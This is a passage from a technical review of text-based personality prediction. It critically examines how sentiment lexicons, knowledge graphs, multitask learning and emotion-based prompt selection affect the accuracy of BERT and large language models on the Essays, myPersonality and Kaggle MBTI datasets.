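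The abstract reports average accuracy gains over the best earlier systems of 6.04% on a Big Five dataset and 6.91% on a Myers-Briggs dataset. It does not give the accuracies themselves, the name of the dictionary or any result without the dictionary. In *Overview of Text Based Personality Prediction Using Deep Learning*, Kelvin and Utomo (2024) give the accuracies as 80.2% for the Big Five and 85% for Myers-Briggs. They describe the network as BERT combined with a convolutional network and a recurrent network, which reads a sequence item by item and carries information forward.

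Kelvin and Utomo also identify the Big Five data as myPersonality. This matters for interpreting the result because the majority baseline averages about 60% on myPersonality but only 51% on Essays. Their review gets at least one dataset wrong, since it also lists myPersonality for Majumder and colleagues, who used Essays. But the arithmetic supports them here, because subtracting the gain of 6.04 points from 80.2% leaves 74.2%, the accuracy they list for an earlier myPersonality system by Tadesse and colleagues (2018).

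If that was the comparison, the gain is weak evidence about the effect of sentiment scores. The earlier system used a different kind of classifier and drew on the structure of users' social networks as well as their language. Ren and colleagues changed the language model, the classifier and the sentiment input, so the 6.04-point gain reflects all three changes together. Controlled comparisons are needed to tell whether the 80% itself can be trusted.

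### Three language models and 111 added features

Christian, Suhartono and colleagues (2021), in *Text based personality prediction from multiple social media data sources*, did run their system with and without the added features. They used three pre-trained models: BERT, RoBERTa, which had more training text, and XLNet, which learned by predicting words in random order. To the output of each they joined 111 numbers:

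- 100 word weights, computed by a method called TF-IGM
- 3 sentiment scores, for the share of positive, negative and neutral content
- 8 scores for the emotions in the NRC lexicon

TF-IGM gives a word a high weight if it occurs often in a text and is concentrated in one class, such as people high on extraversion. The 100 features are the words with the largest weights. A small network processed each joined list, and the final prediction was the average of the three models' probabilities. The team built a separate classifier for each trait.

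They tested the system on the myPersonality sample of 9,917 Facebook statuses by 250 users, and on 46,238 tweets by 502 Indonesian users, which they translated into English with Google Translate. The Facebook labels were self-reports, but a psychology expert assigned the Twitter labels, so the Twitter results measure how well the system matches an expert's impression of the user.

These are the average accuracies over the five traits, in per cent:

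| Language model | Facebook, model alone | Facebook, with features | Twitter, model alone | Twitter, with features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 72.5 | 74.5 | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| RoBERTa | 71.9 | 74.8 | 72.3 | 75.4 |
| XLNet | 72.1 | 75.2 | 72.7 | 75.5 |

The added features raised accuracy in all six comparisons, by 2.0 to 3.2 percentage points. On Facebook, the largest gain was for agreeableness, where BERT rose from 64.7% to 70.1%. The smallest was for conscientiousness, averaging about 0.6 points across the three models. Averaging the three models raised accuracy further. Christian and colleagues report a final average accuracy of 77.34% on both datasets, but their accuracies for the individual traits average 76.75% on Facebook and 76.98% on Twitter.

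It is still unclear how much of the gain came from sentiment, because Christian and colleagues added or removed all 111 features together, and only 11 of them concern sentiment or emotion. The other 100 are words chosen because they separate the two classes. The team doesn't report whether it chose those words from the training texts alone. If it used the whole dataset, information about the test labels would have leaked into the model, and some of the gain would be spurious.

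Their text preparation also weakens the comparison. They used the NLTK software library to expand contractions, remove stop words (very common words that many programs discard) and reduce the remaining words to their stems. NLTK's standard English stop word list includes "I", "do", "not" and "it", so "I don't hate it" becomes "I do not hate it" and then "hate". BERT receives the same processed text as the lexicon, so it can no longer detect the negation. A language model given the original sentences might have gained less from the lexicon, or performed better without it.

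The largest problem is that most users probably have statuses in both the training and test sets. The team counts training and test examples in statuses, so the system predicts a label for each status, and every status carries its author's label. Facebook users in the sample wrote about 40 statuses each on average. The proportions of high and low labels are almost identical in the two sets for all five traits. For openness, 74.3% of statuses are high in both. This would be very unlikely if the team had kept each person's statuses together in one set.

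A model can then score well by recognising people. If someone often posts about their band and those posts have high openness labels in the training set, the model only has to give the next post about the band the same label. Both the language model and the 100 selected words could help with this, even if the model learns nothing about personality that applies to strangers.

The headline accuracy of 86.2%, for openness on Facebook, should also be compared with the 74.3% that always answering "high" would achieve on the test statuses. Averaged over the five traits, the majority baseline is about 60% on Facebook and 62% on Twitter.

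### Following emotion through an essay

An average over the whole text discards the order in which emotions appear. In the two-sentence example above, the average valence was 0.352, while the individual sentences scored 0.503 and 0.05. Kerz, Zanwar and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing on Personality Detection from Verbal Behavior*, instead measured each sentence on 436 features. They called the resulting sequence a "text contour", which for an essay of 40 sentences consists of 40 lists of 436 numbers.

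Of these features, 326 come from ten lexicons, including LIWC, SenticNet, the NRC Emotion Lexicon and the VAD lexicon. Each lexicon feature is the mean score of the words in a sentence that have entries in the lexicon. The remaining features describe vocabulary (77), grammatical complexity (19) and readability (14).

A recurrent network processes the contour forwards and backwards and compresses it into one list of numbers. In the better version of the system, an attention mechanism uses learned weights to make some sentences and features count more than others. BERT separately turns the first 512 tokens of the essay into a second list. The system joins the two lists after each branch has finished processing, an approach called late fusion, and a three-layer classifier makes the prediction. The contour branch has a second advantage over BERT because it also covers the end of a long essay.

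Kerz and colleagues tested the system by ten-fold cross-validation, repeated ten times. Average accuracies on Essays, in per cent, were:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Contours alone, with attention | 60.0 |
| Frozen BERT joined to contours | 61.3 |
| Fine-tuned BERT joined to contours | 62.3 |
| Ten copies of the fine-tuned system, combined | 63.5 |

Kerz and colleagues reported that the last figure was 2.9 points higher than the 60.6% Mehta and colleagues had reached using BERT's embeddings and a small classifier. Frozen BERT with contours was only about 0.7 points better than that earlier result. Fine-tuning added another 1.0 and combining ten copies added 1.2. Kerz and colleagues did not report fine-tuned BERT without the contours, so their results don't show how much the features add to their best single model.

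Even the 0.7 is uncertain, because it compares two teams' systems that also differ in other ways. Both teams tried several settings, such as which of BERT's layers to use, and reported the best. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that choosing settings on the full dataset can overstate performance, and they recommend choosing them within each training portion instead. The final combination step raised the openness score from 66.2% to about 72% but slightly lowered those for agreeableness and neuroticism, so the higher average comes mostly from one trait.

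Contours alone reached 60.0% accuracy, almost the same as the 60.6% for BERT alone. The formula from the first section converts these accuracies to correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. If the two carried unrelated information, joining them should give a correlation of √(0.31² + 0.33²) ≈ 0.45, or about 65% accuracy. The joined system with frozen BERT reached 61.3%. Part of the shortfall may come from the difficulty of training a larger network on so few essays, but the result is what one would expect if the contours and BERT mostly picked up the same cues.

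On the Kaggle forum posts, which have Myers-Briggs labels, almost all of the gain came from fine-tuning. Frozen BERT with contours reached 77.0%, about the same as the 77.1% Mehta and colleagues got from a larger BERT without contours. Fine-tuning the system raised this to 85.4%, possibly because BERT got better at using forum members' mentions of their own type.

Kerz and colleagues also measured how much each group of features mattered. For a given text, they set the features in one or more groups to zero and recorded how the predicted probability changed. They fitted a linear model to many such changes to give each group a weight, then combined the weights across texts into an importance score. The emotional and sentiment features ranked first for every Big Five trait. On openness they scored 18.5 against 12.9 for vocabulary, and on neuroticism 16.6 against 10.2. They scored highest on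 conscientiousness, at 21.4, which fits the earlier finding that SenticNet's aptitude dimension correlates with that trait.

The emotional group ranks first partly because of how Kerz and colleagues drew the groups. It contains three quarters of all the features, so setting it to zero removes most of the input. It also includes all of LIWC, whose categories for topics and pronouns have little to do with feelings. Some of the differences between high and low scorers do fit the psychology of these traits. Extraverts' essays contained a larger share of positive words, and people high on neuroticism referred to themselves more and used more words for sadness, anxiety and disappointment. But the team ran the importance test only on the model without BERT, so a group can come first even if BERT already captures all the information in it.

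## Benchmark models that build sentiment knowledge into graphs, training or prompts

Adding precomputed sentiment scores to an embedding keeps the lexicon's mistakes, such as scoring "I don't hate it" as negative. Other researchers add emotion information earlier, so it can interact with the surrounding words or change what the network learns. Some add emotion nodes to a graph of the text, some train one network on emotions and traits together, and some use emotion to choose the examples in a prompt for a large language model.

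All of these designs assume that the emotion in a text is evidence of its writer's traits. Studies have found that most correlations between the two are around 0.1, so it matters whether a design learns the strength of the link from the training data or fixes it in advance.

### Emotion nodes in a graph of words

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022) turned texts into graphs, which are sets of linked nodes, in *A lexical psycholinguistic knowledge-guided graph neural network for interpretable personality detection*. Their model uses a dictionary of 2,043 personality words and a graph whose word nodes are joined to emotion nodes from SenticNet.

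A graph records which words have links to each other, but it doesn't record their order. Zhu and colleagues therefore added position weights, and their example is the sentence "I really don't hate you". Suppose, for illustration, that a word's weight is 1 minus its distance from the personality word "hate", divided by the length of the sentence:

| Word | I | really | don't | hate | you |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
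| Distance from "hate" | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

"I don't really hate you" uses the same words but is more grudging. Here "don't" would get 0.6 and "really" 0.8, so the network gets different input for the two sentences, although their average lexicon scores would be the same.

The network then updates its nodes by message passing. In each round, every node collects the numbers of its neighbours and combines them with its own:

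h′ᵢ = f(Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · W · hⱼ)

Here hⱼ is the list of numbers for node j, aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between nodes i and j, W is a table of learned weights, and f is a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The sum includes node i itself.

A toy version with two numbers per node, one for hostility and one for negation, shows what this adds. "Hate" starts at (1, 0), "don't" at (0, 1) and the other words at (0, 0). In this example, SenticNet links "hate" to an anger node, which also starts at (1, 0). If we leave out W and f and use the position weights above as link strengths, then after one round "hate" has its own (1, 0), plus (1, 0) from the anger node, plus 0.8 × (0, 1) from "don't", for a total of (2, 0.8). In "I hate you" it would be (2, 0). In the second round, the anger node adds the numbers for "hate", so its negation number also rises above zero. A real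 network starts from embeddings with hundreds of numbers, none of which represents hostility alone, but it can learn the same kind of correction.

After the last round, a readout step combines the nodes' lists of numbers into one list for the whole text, usually by adding or averaging them. Classification and training then work as in the simpler systems.

In this design, the dictionary and SenticNet's links between words and emotions are fixed before training, and the network learns only how much each of them counts towards a trait. If SenticNet links a word to the wrong emotion, the network can learn to give that link less weight, provided the training essays use the word often enough.

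Zhu and colleagues tested the value of the emotion knowledge by removing the knowledge graph and changing nothing else. The model's score on Essays fell from 80.9% to 76.7%. Mehta and colleagues had reached 60.6% with BERT on the same essays, so the emotion knowledge accounts for about a fifth of the 20-point lead over that earlier result. Other researchers dispute whether any model gets near 80% on these essays.

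### Encyclopaedia facts with emotion scores attached

Ramezani, Feizi-Derakhshi and Balafar (2022), in *Knowledge Graph-Enabled Text-Based Automatic Personality Prediction*, used a much larger graph, made mostly of facts about the world from DBpedia, a database that volunteers extract from Wikipedia. DBpedia stores each fact as a triple, such as (Louvre, is located, Paris), and its 2016 release describes about six million things in 9.5 billion triples.

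For each of the 2,467 essays, their program:

1. Removed punctuation and stop words, reduced the remaining words to dictionary forms, picked out names of people, places and organisations, and deleted duplicates.
2. Looked up every remaining item in DBpedia and collected all the triples directly connected to it.
3. Added information from DBpedia's classification of things into 768 classes, from the NRC Emotion Intensity Lexicon, which scores about 10,000 words on eight emotions, and from the MRC psycholinguistic database, which holds up to 26 properties for each of about 150,000 words.
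4. Turned the graph into numbers with RDF2vec, a method that takes random walks along the links and treats each walk as if it were a sentence. Things that turn up in similar walks get similar lists of 500 numbers.
5. Passed the resulting table, with one row per concept, to a neural network that predicted all five traits.

Preparing the essays took more than four months on a desktop computer. The graph for one sample essay had 226,763 nodes and 532,146 links.

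The emotion scores are a tiny part of a graph that size. If an essay contains 200 different words from the emotion lexicon and each has all eight scores, that adds 1,600 values, under 1% of the sample graph's nodes. RDF2vec may also lose the size of the scores. It learns from which nodes appear near each other on the walks, so it would treat fear scores of 0.81 and 0.82 as two separate labels rather than nearly equal numbers.

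The first step discards even more information. It removes stop words with NLTK, which deletes "not", as it did for Christian and colleagues. It also deletes duplicate words, so a student who writes "sad" ten times gets the same graph as one who writes it once, even though the correlations between emotion words and traits all come from how often people use the words.

The results were still higher than the best earlier one the team listed for Essays, 61.9%. Average accuracy was 66.3% with a convolutional network, 68.0% with a simple recurrent network, 68.4% with an LSTM (a recurrent network with a longer memory) and 71.5% with an LSTM that processes the sequence in both directions. Ramezani and colleagues attribute the recurrent networks' higher accuracy to their ability to follow dependencies between words in a sequence. It isn't clear how much of the sequence remained, since the program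 had deleted duplicates and stop words and replaced the text with a table of concepts.

They did not test the system without the emotion lexicon, but they also built a second system that comes close to that test. *Text-Based Automatic Personality Prediction Using KGrAt-Net* (Ramezani, Feizi-Derakhshi and Balafar, 2022) uses DBpedia again but no emotion lexicon. It keeps only the links whose two ends both occur in the essay and drops their labels, so the Mona Lisa and Leonardo da Vinci stay connected but the graph no longer records how they are related. It then merges the graphs of all the essays into one and adds a node for each essay, linked to everything that essay mentions.

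KGrAt-Net predicts the traits of the essay nodes with an attention mechanism, which learns how much each neighbour of a node should count. It gives every neighbour j of node i a score eᵢⱼ, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

If an essay has three neighbours with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The essay's new list of numbers is the sum of its neighbours' lists, weighted by those shares. Because the network has several layers, information can also pass between essays through the things they both mention.

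KGrAt-Net averaged 70.3%, or 72.4% with RDF2vec embeddings added. The earlier system, which used emotion scores, reached 71.5%. The two systems differ in more than the lexicon, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the emotion scores, but there is no sign that the scores helped much. DBpedia more likely helps with topic than with emotion. For example, a graph that connects "anime", a word associated with introverts on Facebook, with related entries could help with a topic that only a few students mention.

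### Graphs that group sentences or let a model draw the links

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) argued in *PS-GCN* that earlier deep learning systems overlooked psychological knowledge about language. Their model combines a graph of this knowledge with sentiment features. It also groups related sentences and extracts the sentiment they carry together, which may reduce the dilution that comes from averaging over a whole essay.

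They report significant gains in accuracy on several datasets. A comparison by another team is less favourable. Shen, Razzak and colleagues (2025), in *EmoPerso*, list scores for PS-GCN and ten other earlier systems on two sets of texts with Myers-Briggs labels, the Kaggle forum posts and PANDORA. The scores are macro-F1, which differs from accuracy. For each label, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, recall is the share of people with the label whom the model finds, and

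F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two labels, so it penalises a model that ignores the rarer label. A model that always answers "introvert" on the Kaggle set gets 77% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only about 44%, because its F1 for extraverts is zero.

PS-GCN, which adds psychological knowledge and sentiment to a graph, has a macro-F1 of 68.5% on Kaggle and 59.5% on PANDORA. D-DGCN, a graph network that links a user's posts to one another and represents each post with BERT, scores 71.4% and 61.4%. On these figures, adding psychological knowledge and sentiment gave no advantage over a good graph of the posts themselves.

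*LL4G* (Shen, Long and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed graph with one built by a large language model, which generates numerical features for the nodes and infers the links between nodes, including links that the text only implies. This avoids the errors of a hand-built list, but the links are less transparent than SenticNet's.

### Training on emotions and traits together

A network can gain knowledge about emotion from a lexicon or through multitask learning, in which it learns to recognise emotion and predict personality together and can share what it learns between the two tasks. Li, Kazameini and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Learning for Emotion and Personality Detection*, justified this approach with the known links between traits and emotions, such as the link between neuroticism and negative emotion.

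The study used three sets of sentences. The personality set was the myPersonality sample of 9,917 Facebook statuses. One emotion set, ISEAR, has 7,666 sentences labeled with seven emotions, including shame and guilt. The other, TEC, has 21,051 tweets sorted into six emotions by hashtags such as #joy or #anger. Nobody in the study has both an emotion label and a personality label. The network can learn from the tweets which words signal sadness and from the statuses which words signal neuroticism, but it has no data on whether sad tweeters are neurotic. The tasks can therefore share only useful features of language.

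The system has two convolutional networks, one per task, with gates between them. A gate takes the features c that one network has computed, multiplies each by a number between 0 and 1, and adds the results to the features of the other network. Li and colleagues found that the choice of multiplier mattered. Their best gate uses softmax:

passed on = softmax(c) × c

With features of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax shares are again 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the gate passes on about 1.33, 0.24 and 0. A gate that computes each multiplier separately with a sigmoid function would pass on 1.76, 0.73 and 0. The softmax gate favours the strongest feature more, which is meant to keep irrelevant information from crossing over.

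The training loss is the sum of the personality loss and the emotion loss, weighted equally. Because the datasets differ in size, the team pairs each batch of emotion sentences with several batches of statuses and updates the network over the whole group. They adapted this procedure from a few-shot learning method.

These are the accuracies on personality, in per cent:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
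| Personality only | 62.2 |
| With ISEAR, sigmoid-weighted gate | 60.8 |
| With ISEAR, softmax gate | 62.8 |
| With TEC, sigmoid-weighted gate | 61.2 |
| With TEC, softmax gate | 63.1 |

Learning about emotion raised scores by 0.5 to 0.9 points with the best gate and lowered them by one point or more with the sigmoid-weighted gate. The test set has about 2,000 statuses, so chance could easily produce a gain of under one point. The paper reports larger improvements, 0.75 points with ISEAR and 2.09 with TEC, but these are averages over accuracy, precision, recall and F1. Most of the TEC gain comes from recall, which rose from 82.6% to 86.1%, and a model can raise its recall by predicting "high" more often.

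All the accuracies are also close to the majority baseline of about 60%. The team split the statuses at random, so most users probably have statuses in both the training and test sets, as in Christian and colleagues' experiment. Even with that advantage, the network learned little about personality from single statuses. Sharing features with an emotion task made very little difference, which is still useful to know because the network could learn from the training data how much weight to give the link.

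### Emotion labels that the system makes for itself

Shen and colleagues' own system, also called EmoPerso, applies multitask learning without any separate emotion dataset. It generates emotion labels for the same posts that carry the personality labels. The source of these labels is a set of surface cues, such as adjectives like "excited" and "frustrated", intensifiers like "really", and exclamation marks. The language model underneath is DeepSeek-V3, a large open model released in late 2024, which the team left frozen. Training proceeds as follows:

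1. DeepSeek-V3 rewrites each post in a formal, an expressive and a concise style, and fills in words that the program has blanked out. This gives more varied training text.
2. The model encodes the text, and two small networks turn the result into a personality vector and an emotion vector.
3. The system predicts the personality labels from one vector and the home-made emotion labels from the other. The personality penalty gets a weight of 0.7 and the emotion penalty 0.3.
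4. The personality vector attends to individual words in the text, and the emotion vector then decides how much each of them counts.
5. DeepSeek-V3 writes several short chains of reasoning about the author. The system picks one by two criteria, how much it reduces uncertainty about the personality labels and how closely it goes with the emotion features, and adds its embedding to the final prediction.

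Several of these steps build a link between emotion and personality into the system. Step 5 favours reasoning that involves emotion. Training also includes a penalty of 1 − cos(personality vector, emotion vector), which is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. This pushes the network to represent a person's personality and emotions similarly, whether or not the labels support it. The team later plots the two kinds of vector and takes their substantial overlap as a sign of shared patterns, but the penalty would tend to create such an overlap anyway.

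The rewriting can also add emotion to a text that had little. In one of the team's examples, a forum post describes matter-of-factly how the writer keeps running left and getting shot in a video game. The expressive version ends with "so frustrating!", which contains an adjective, an intensifier and an exclamation mark, all cues that the system uses to label emotions. If the labels come from the rewritten post, they reflect frustration that DeepSeek-V3 added.

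EmoPerso's results are strong. Its macro-F1 was 81.1% on Kaggle, nine points above the best earlier system in the comparison, and 68.6% on PANDORA, 5.6 points above. The team removed words that directly match the personality labels, which addresses the best-known problem with the Kaggle posts, and averaged ten runs. They also tested the system with parts removed:

| Version | Kaggle | PANDORA |
|---|---|---|
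| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 66.8 | 60.5 |
| Without emotion features | 73.0 | 63.2 |
| Without joint training | 74.8 | 64.0 |
| Without reasoning chains | 75.4 | 64.2 |
| Without generated text | 76.5 | 64.8 |
| Full system | 81.1 | 68.6 |

Emotion has the largest effect of any component, and the 8.0-point drop on Kaggle when it is removed is the best result for emotion in this literature. However, the drops from the four removals in the table add up to 24.5 points on Kaggle, while the full system is only 14.3 points better than DeepSeek-V3 alone. The parts depend on one another, so these drops are not separate contributions. Removing emotion disables much of the design, because the emotion vector also sets the word weights and helps to choose the reasoning. A system built without emotion from the start might have lost less.

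EmoPerso's biggest limitation for Big Five prediction is that Shen and colleagues tested it only on Myers-Briggs types. They used the 9,084 PANDORA users with Myers-Briggs labels, which came mostly from short self-descriptions on Reddit, rather than the 1,608 with Big Five scores. Myers-Briggs has no counterpart to neuroticism, so the experiments leave out the trait that an emotion-based method could help most to predict.

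### Choosing a prompt's examples by emotion

Large language models can also predict traits from instructions and a few worked examples, without any change to the model, so the choice of examples matters. *EERPD* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) chooses them by emotion and by emotion regulation, which is how a person manages emotional responses. This is a different team from the one behind the multitask network. Psychologists have found that emotion regulation correlates with personality, and the EERPD team reasons that it is a better guide than passing emotion because it is stable over time.

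EERPD uses GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. For a new essay:

1. GPT-3.5 sorts the sentences into emotion sentences, which react to a recent event, and emotion regulation sentences, which reflect something lasting about the writer.
2. RoBERTa turns each group into a list of numbers, Vₑ and Vᵣ, and the program combines them as V = αVₑ + (1 − α)Vᵣ.
3. The program compares V with the same combination for every training text and retrieves the two closest.
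4. GPT-3.5 receives the two texts with their correct labels and a written explanation of each, then the new essay, and answers for each trait.

The design does not specify which emotions go with which traits. It relies only on the assumption that people with similar personalities show similar patterns of emotion and regulation, which would make the two nearest texts useful examples.

The sorting in step 1 is loose. One of the prompt's model sentences, "I am anxious because of the upcoming exam", is a clear case of passing emotion. But the prompt also gives "Giving new meaning to 'Game' theory" as an example of emotion regulation, because it expresses a general viewpoint. Another example is a forum member's remark about their IQ scores. Neither is about controlling a feeling. The emotion regulation group seems to consist of any sentences that aren't about a recent event, which is a much broader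 category than the one the psychological findings cover.

Accuracies on Essays, averaged over the five traits, were:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| LIWC features with an SVM | 52.0 |
| GPT-3.5, two random examples | 55.6 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 57.6 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 58.4 |
| PsyCoT, which prompts GPT-3.5 with questionnaire items | 59.6 |
| EERPD | 62.4 |

To save money, Li and colleagues tested EERPD on a random 10% of the test texts. That is at most 247 essays, so the margin of error is about six points on any one trait and roughly three on the average across traits. EERPD's lead of nearly seven points over random examples is therefore probably real, but its lead of under three points over PsyCoT may be due to chance.

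The gain is uneven across traits. EERPD did best on conscientiousness (68.0%) and worst on neuroticism (56.0%), where GPT-3.5 with no examples scored higher (57.5%). Selecting by emotion therefore helped least with neuroticism, the trait most closely tied to emotion. Li and colleagues suggest this is because language agrees only weakly with questionnaire scores for neuroticism, as earlier work on social media had found.

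The ablation that separates emotion from emotion regulation has a full table only for the Kaggle posts, with Myers-Briggs labels and a sample of 100 people:

| How the program chose the two examples | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 80.4 |
| By emotion sentences only | 71.3 |
| By emotion regulation sentences only | 71.4 |
| By both | 87.2 |

The team concludes that emotion and regulation both contribute, but choosing by either one alone was nine points worse than choosing at random. If each carried some information about personality, each alone should have done at least slightly better than random. With 100 people, the margin of error on each figure is about eight points, so some of this pattern could be noise.

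It is also uncertain which component matters more. Accuracy peaked at α = 0.7, which Li and colleagues take to mean that emotion regulation is more predictive. But α is the weight on emotion in the step 2 formula, so 0.7 would favour emotion over emotion regulation. Their description of the ablation uses α the other way round. The published algorithm has a similar error and, if followed literally, would retrieve the two least similar texts.

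The Kaggle prompt for GPT-3.5 includes one piece of knowledge unrelated to emotion, that a person classified as extraverted is more likely to be a "perceiving" type. This correlation between the labels could raise accuracy on the perceiving dimension without any reading of the text.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the retrieved examples revealed the answers. They found no significant correlation between the selected examples and the test texts, and concluded that EERPD teaches GPT-3.5 a way of reasoning. If they compared personality labels, as the purpose of the test implies, this result fits poorly with the method's rationale. EERPD retrieves examples by emotion on the assumption that people with similar personalities express emotion in similar ways. If so, the retrieved writers should have resembled the test writers in personality more often than chance.

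## Controlled comparisons: what sentiment adds and why accuracies disagree

Most of the systems above changed several parts at once, so their accuracies don't show how much the emotional information contributed. A cleaner test is to train the same classifier on the same essays, with and without the added features. Mehta and colleagues did this in 2020, using BERT's embedding as one input and their 123 hand-built features as the other.

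### The same essays, with and without the features

They used ten-fold cross-validation. Because the outcome depends on the network's random starting weights and on the order of the training essays, they repeated the procedure with ten random seeds and averaged the results. Accuracies on Essays, in per cent, were:

| Input | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Average |
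|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (majority baseline) | 51.5 | 50.8 | 51.7 | 53.1 | 50.0 | 51.4 |
| Features only | 60.4 | 57.3 | 56.9 | 57.0 | 59.8 | 58.3 |
| BERT only | 64.6 | 59.2 | 60.0 | 58.8 | 60.5 | 60.6 |
| BERT and features | 61.1 | 57.4 | 57.9 | 58.6 | 60.5 | 59.1 |

The features alone beat the baseline by about seven points, but adding them to BERT lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points. Openness lost 3.5 points, extraversion 2.1 and conscientiousness 1.8. Agreeableness and neuroticism hardly changed, even though they have the clearest links to emotion words.

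With about 2,500 test essays, the standard error of the five-trait average is roughly 0.4 points, so a loss of 1.5 points is probably not due to which essays were chosen. But other design decisions matter about as much. Replacing the small neural network with an SVM cut BERT's accuracy from 60.6% to 58.7%, and replacing BERT with its larger version cut it to 59.7%. The team searched for the best BERT settings, such as which layer to read, and a combined system might have done better with settings tuned for it. On the Kaggle posts, the features raised average accuracy slightly, from 75.9% to 76.3%.

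The experiment tests 123 features together, and only 16 of them come from emotional word resources: five from SenticNet, eight from the NRC lexicon and three from the VAD lexicon. Most of the others are LIWC categories and similar measures, a few of which also concern emotion.

### Why more information can lower accuracy

A classifier gains from a second input only to the extent that it differs from the first. Suppose two predictors correlate with a trait at r₁ and r₂, and with each other at c. The best weighted combination then has

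R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2·r₁·r₂·c) / (1 − c²)

BERT's 60.6% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of 0.33, and the features' 58.3% to 0.26. If the two predictors were uncorrelated, combining them would give 0.42, or about 64% accuracy. If they correlated with each other at 0.5, the combined accuracy would be about 61%, and at 0.79 the features would add nothing. A high correlation is plausible because both inputs come from the same words.

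Overlap explains a gain of zero, but noise probably causes the drop in accuracy. The network has to estimate weights for every extra feature from about 2,200 training essays. In those essays, a useless feature will correlate slightly with the trait by chance, so the network gives it some weight and carries that mistake over to the test essays.

The effect is easy to estimate for ordinary linear regression, where each useless feature adds noise to the predictions with a variance of about 1/2,200 of the trait's own, so 123 useless features would add about 5%. BERT's signal accounts for 0.33², or about 11%, of the trait's variance. Adding the noise would cut the correlation from 0.33 to about 0.27, and accuracy from 60.6% to just under 59%. The close match with the observed 59.1% is partly coincidence, because Mehta and colleagues' network is not a linear regression and their features are not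 all useless. Still, noise alone could produce a loss of this size.

Sentiment features have a fair chance of helping when training data are plentiful or the language model is weak. With few essays and a good embedding, they help only if they provide enough new information to outweigh the noise they add.

### What the features contributed

Mehta and colleagues also examined which features drove the predictions of the model that used no BERT. They used SHAP values, a method that estimates how much a feature changes a prediction, averaged over the different combinations of other features that could accompany it. They list the three most influential features for each trait:

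| Trait | Most influential features |
|---|---|
| Openness | unique words, "I" and similar pronouns, words about thinking |
| Conscientiousness | references to oneself, words about causes, share of distinct words |
| Extraversion | how easily the words evoke an image, number of sentences, age at which people learn the words |
| Agreeableness | pronouns, swear words, syllables per word |
| Neuroticism | apostrophes, anger words, syllables per word |

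Of these fifteen entries, only anger words and perhaps swear words concern emotion, and both belong to the older set of features that includes LIWC. None of the fifteen comes from SenticNet, the NRC lexicon or the VAD lexicon. Further down the ranking, anxiety words also influenced the predictions for neuroticism.

The top feature for openness had the strongest correlation in the list, at −0.173. The team describes it as a count of unique words, but its label, "Dic", is LIWC's usual name for the share of a text's words that its dictionary contains. If that is what it measures, open students tend to use a larger share of words that the dictionary does not list, and a larger lexicon would not necessarily help.

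This ranking seems to contradict Kerz and colleagues, who found that emotional features were the most important group for every trait. But they switched off 326 emotional and LIWC features together, whereas SHAP scores each feature separately. Dozens of weak, overlapping emotion features can therefore matter as a group even though none ranks near the top.

### Fine-tuned BERT without a lexicon

Kerz and colleagues reported no result for fine-tuned BERT without their features, but Saeteros and colleagues come close to supplying one. They fine-tuned BERT for four traits and RoBERTa for agreeableness, where BERT had performed poorly, and added no lexicon. They trained on 90% of the essays, reserving a tenth of those for choosing the settings, and tested on the remaining 10%. Accuracy was 63.7% for openness, 62.0% for extraversion and neuroticism, 60.2% for conscientiousness and 59.0% for agreeableness.

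Saeteros and colleagues' average is 61.4%, while Kerz and colleagues' best single model, which combined fine-tuned BERT with hundreds of lexicon features, reached 62.3%. Saeteros and colleagues tested on only about 250 essays, so their average has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the 0.9-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference. If the lexicon features help a fine-tuned model, the gain on Essays is probably small.

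Saeteros and colleagues also analysed the trained models with integrated gradients, a technique that scores each word by how much it raised or lowered a prediction. "Hate" ranked highest for neuroticism, and the list also included words like "hurt" and "wrong". BERT had learned to use emotional words from the labelled essays alone, as one would expect if it already encoded most of the information in a lexicon.

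Some entries are odder, such as "love" and "people" ranking high for neuroticism and "hate" being among the top words for agreeableness. "Sorority" and "college" led the list for extraversion, which would help little with writers who are not American students. The team analysed only texts that the model had classified correctly, so the lists probably make the model look more sensible than it is.

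### Type names in the Myers-Briggs posts

Accuracies on the Kaggle forum posts are much higher than on Essays, and several sentiment-based systems report their largest gains there. Saeteros and colleagues tested how much of this success comes from forum members naming their own type. They made three versions of the posts:

- the original text
- a version in which they replaced type names such as "INFP" with a marker for an unknown word, which affected 1.6% of the words
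- a version in which they replaced the same share of words at random

They trained a separate BERT model on each version and measured the area under the curve (AUC). For introversion, AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen introvert a higher introversion score than a randomly chosen extravert. Guessing gives 0.5, however unbalanced the labels are.

| Dimension | Original | Type names hidden | Random words hidden |
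|---|---|---|---|
| Introverted or extraverted | 0.739 | 0.596 | 0.729 |
| Intuitive or sensing | 0.735 | 0.565 | 0.751 |
| Feeling or thinking | 0.816 | 0.744 | 0.814 |
| Judging or perceiving | 0.743 | 0.600 | 0.731 |

Hiding the type names removed well over half of the model's advantage over guessing on three of the four dimensions. Hiding random words made almost no difference, so the loss came from the type names, not from damage to the text. Accuracy on introversion fell from 83.4% to 76.4%, about what a program would get by labeling everyone an introvert.

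Even the lower figures may be too high. After the masking, the marker for hidden words was the strongest sign of extraversion, presumably because extraverts on the forum mention types more often or mention different ones. The masking also left in place other codes that members used, including "7w6", from a different personality scheme, the Enneagram.

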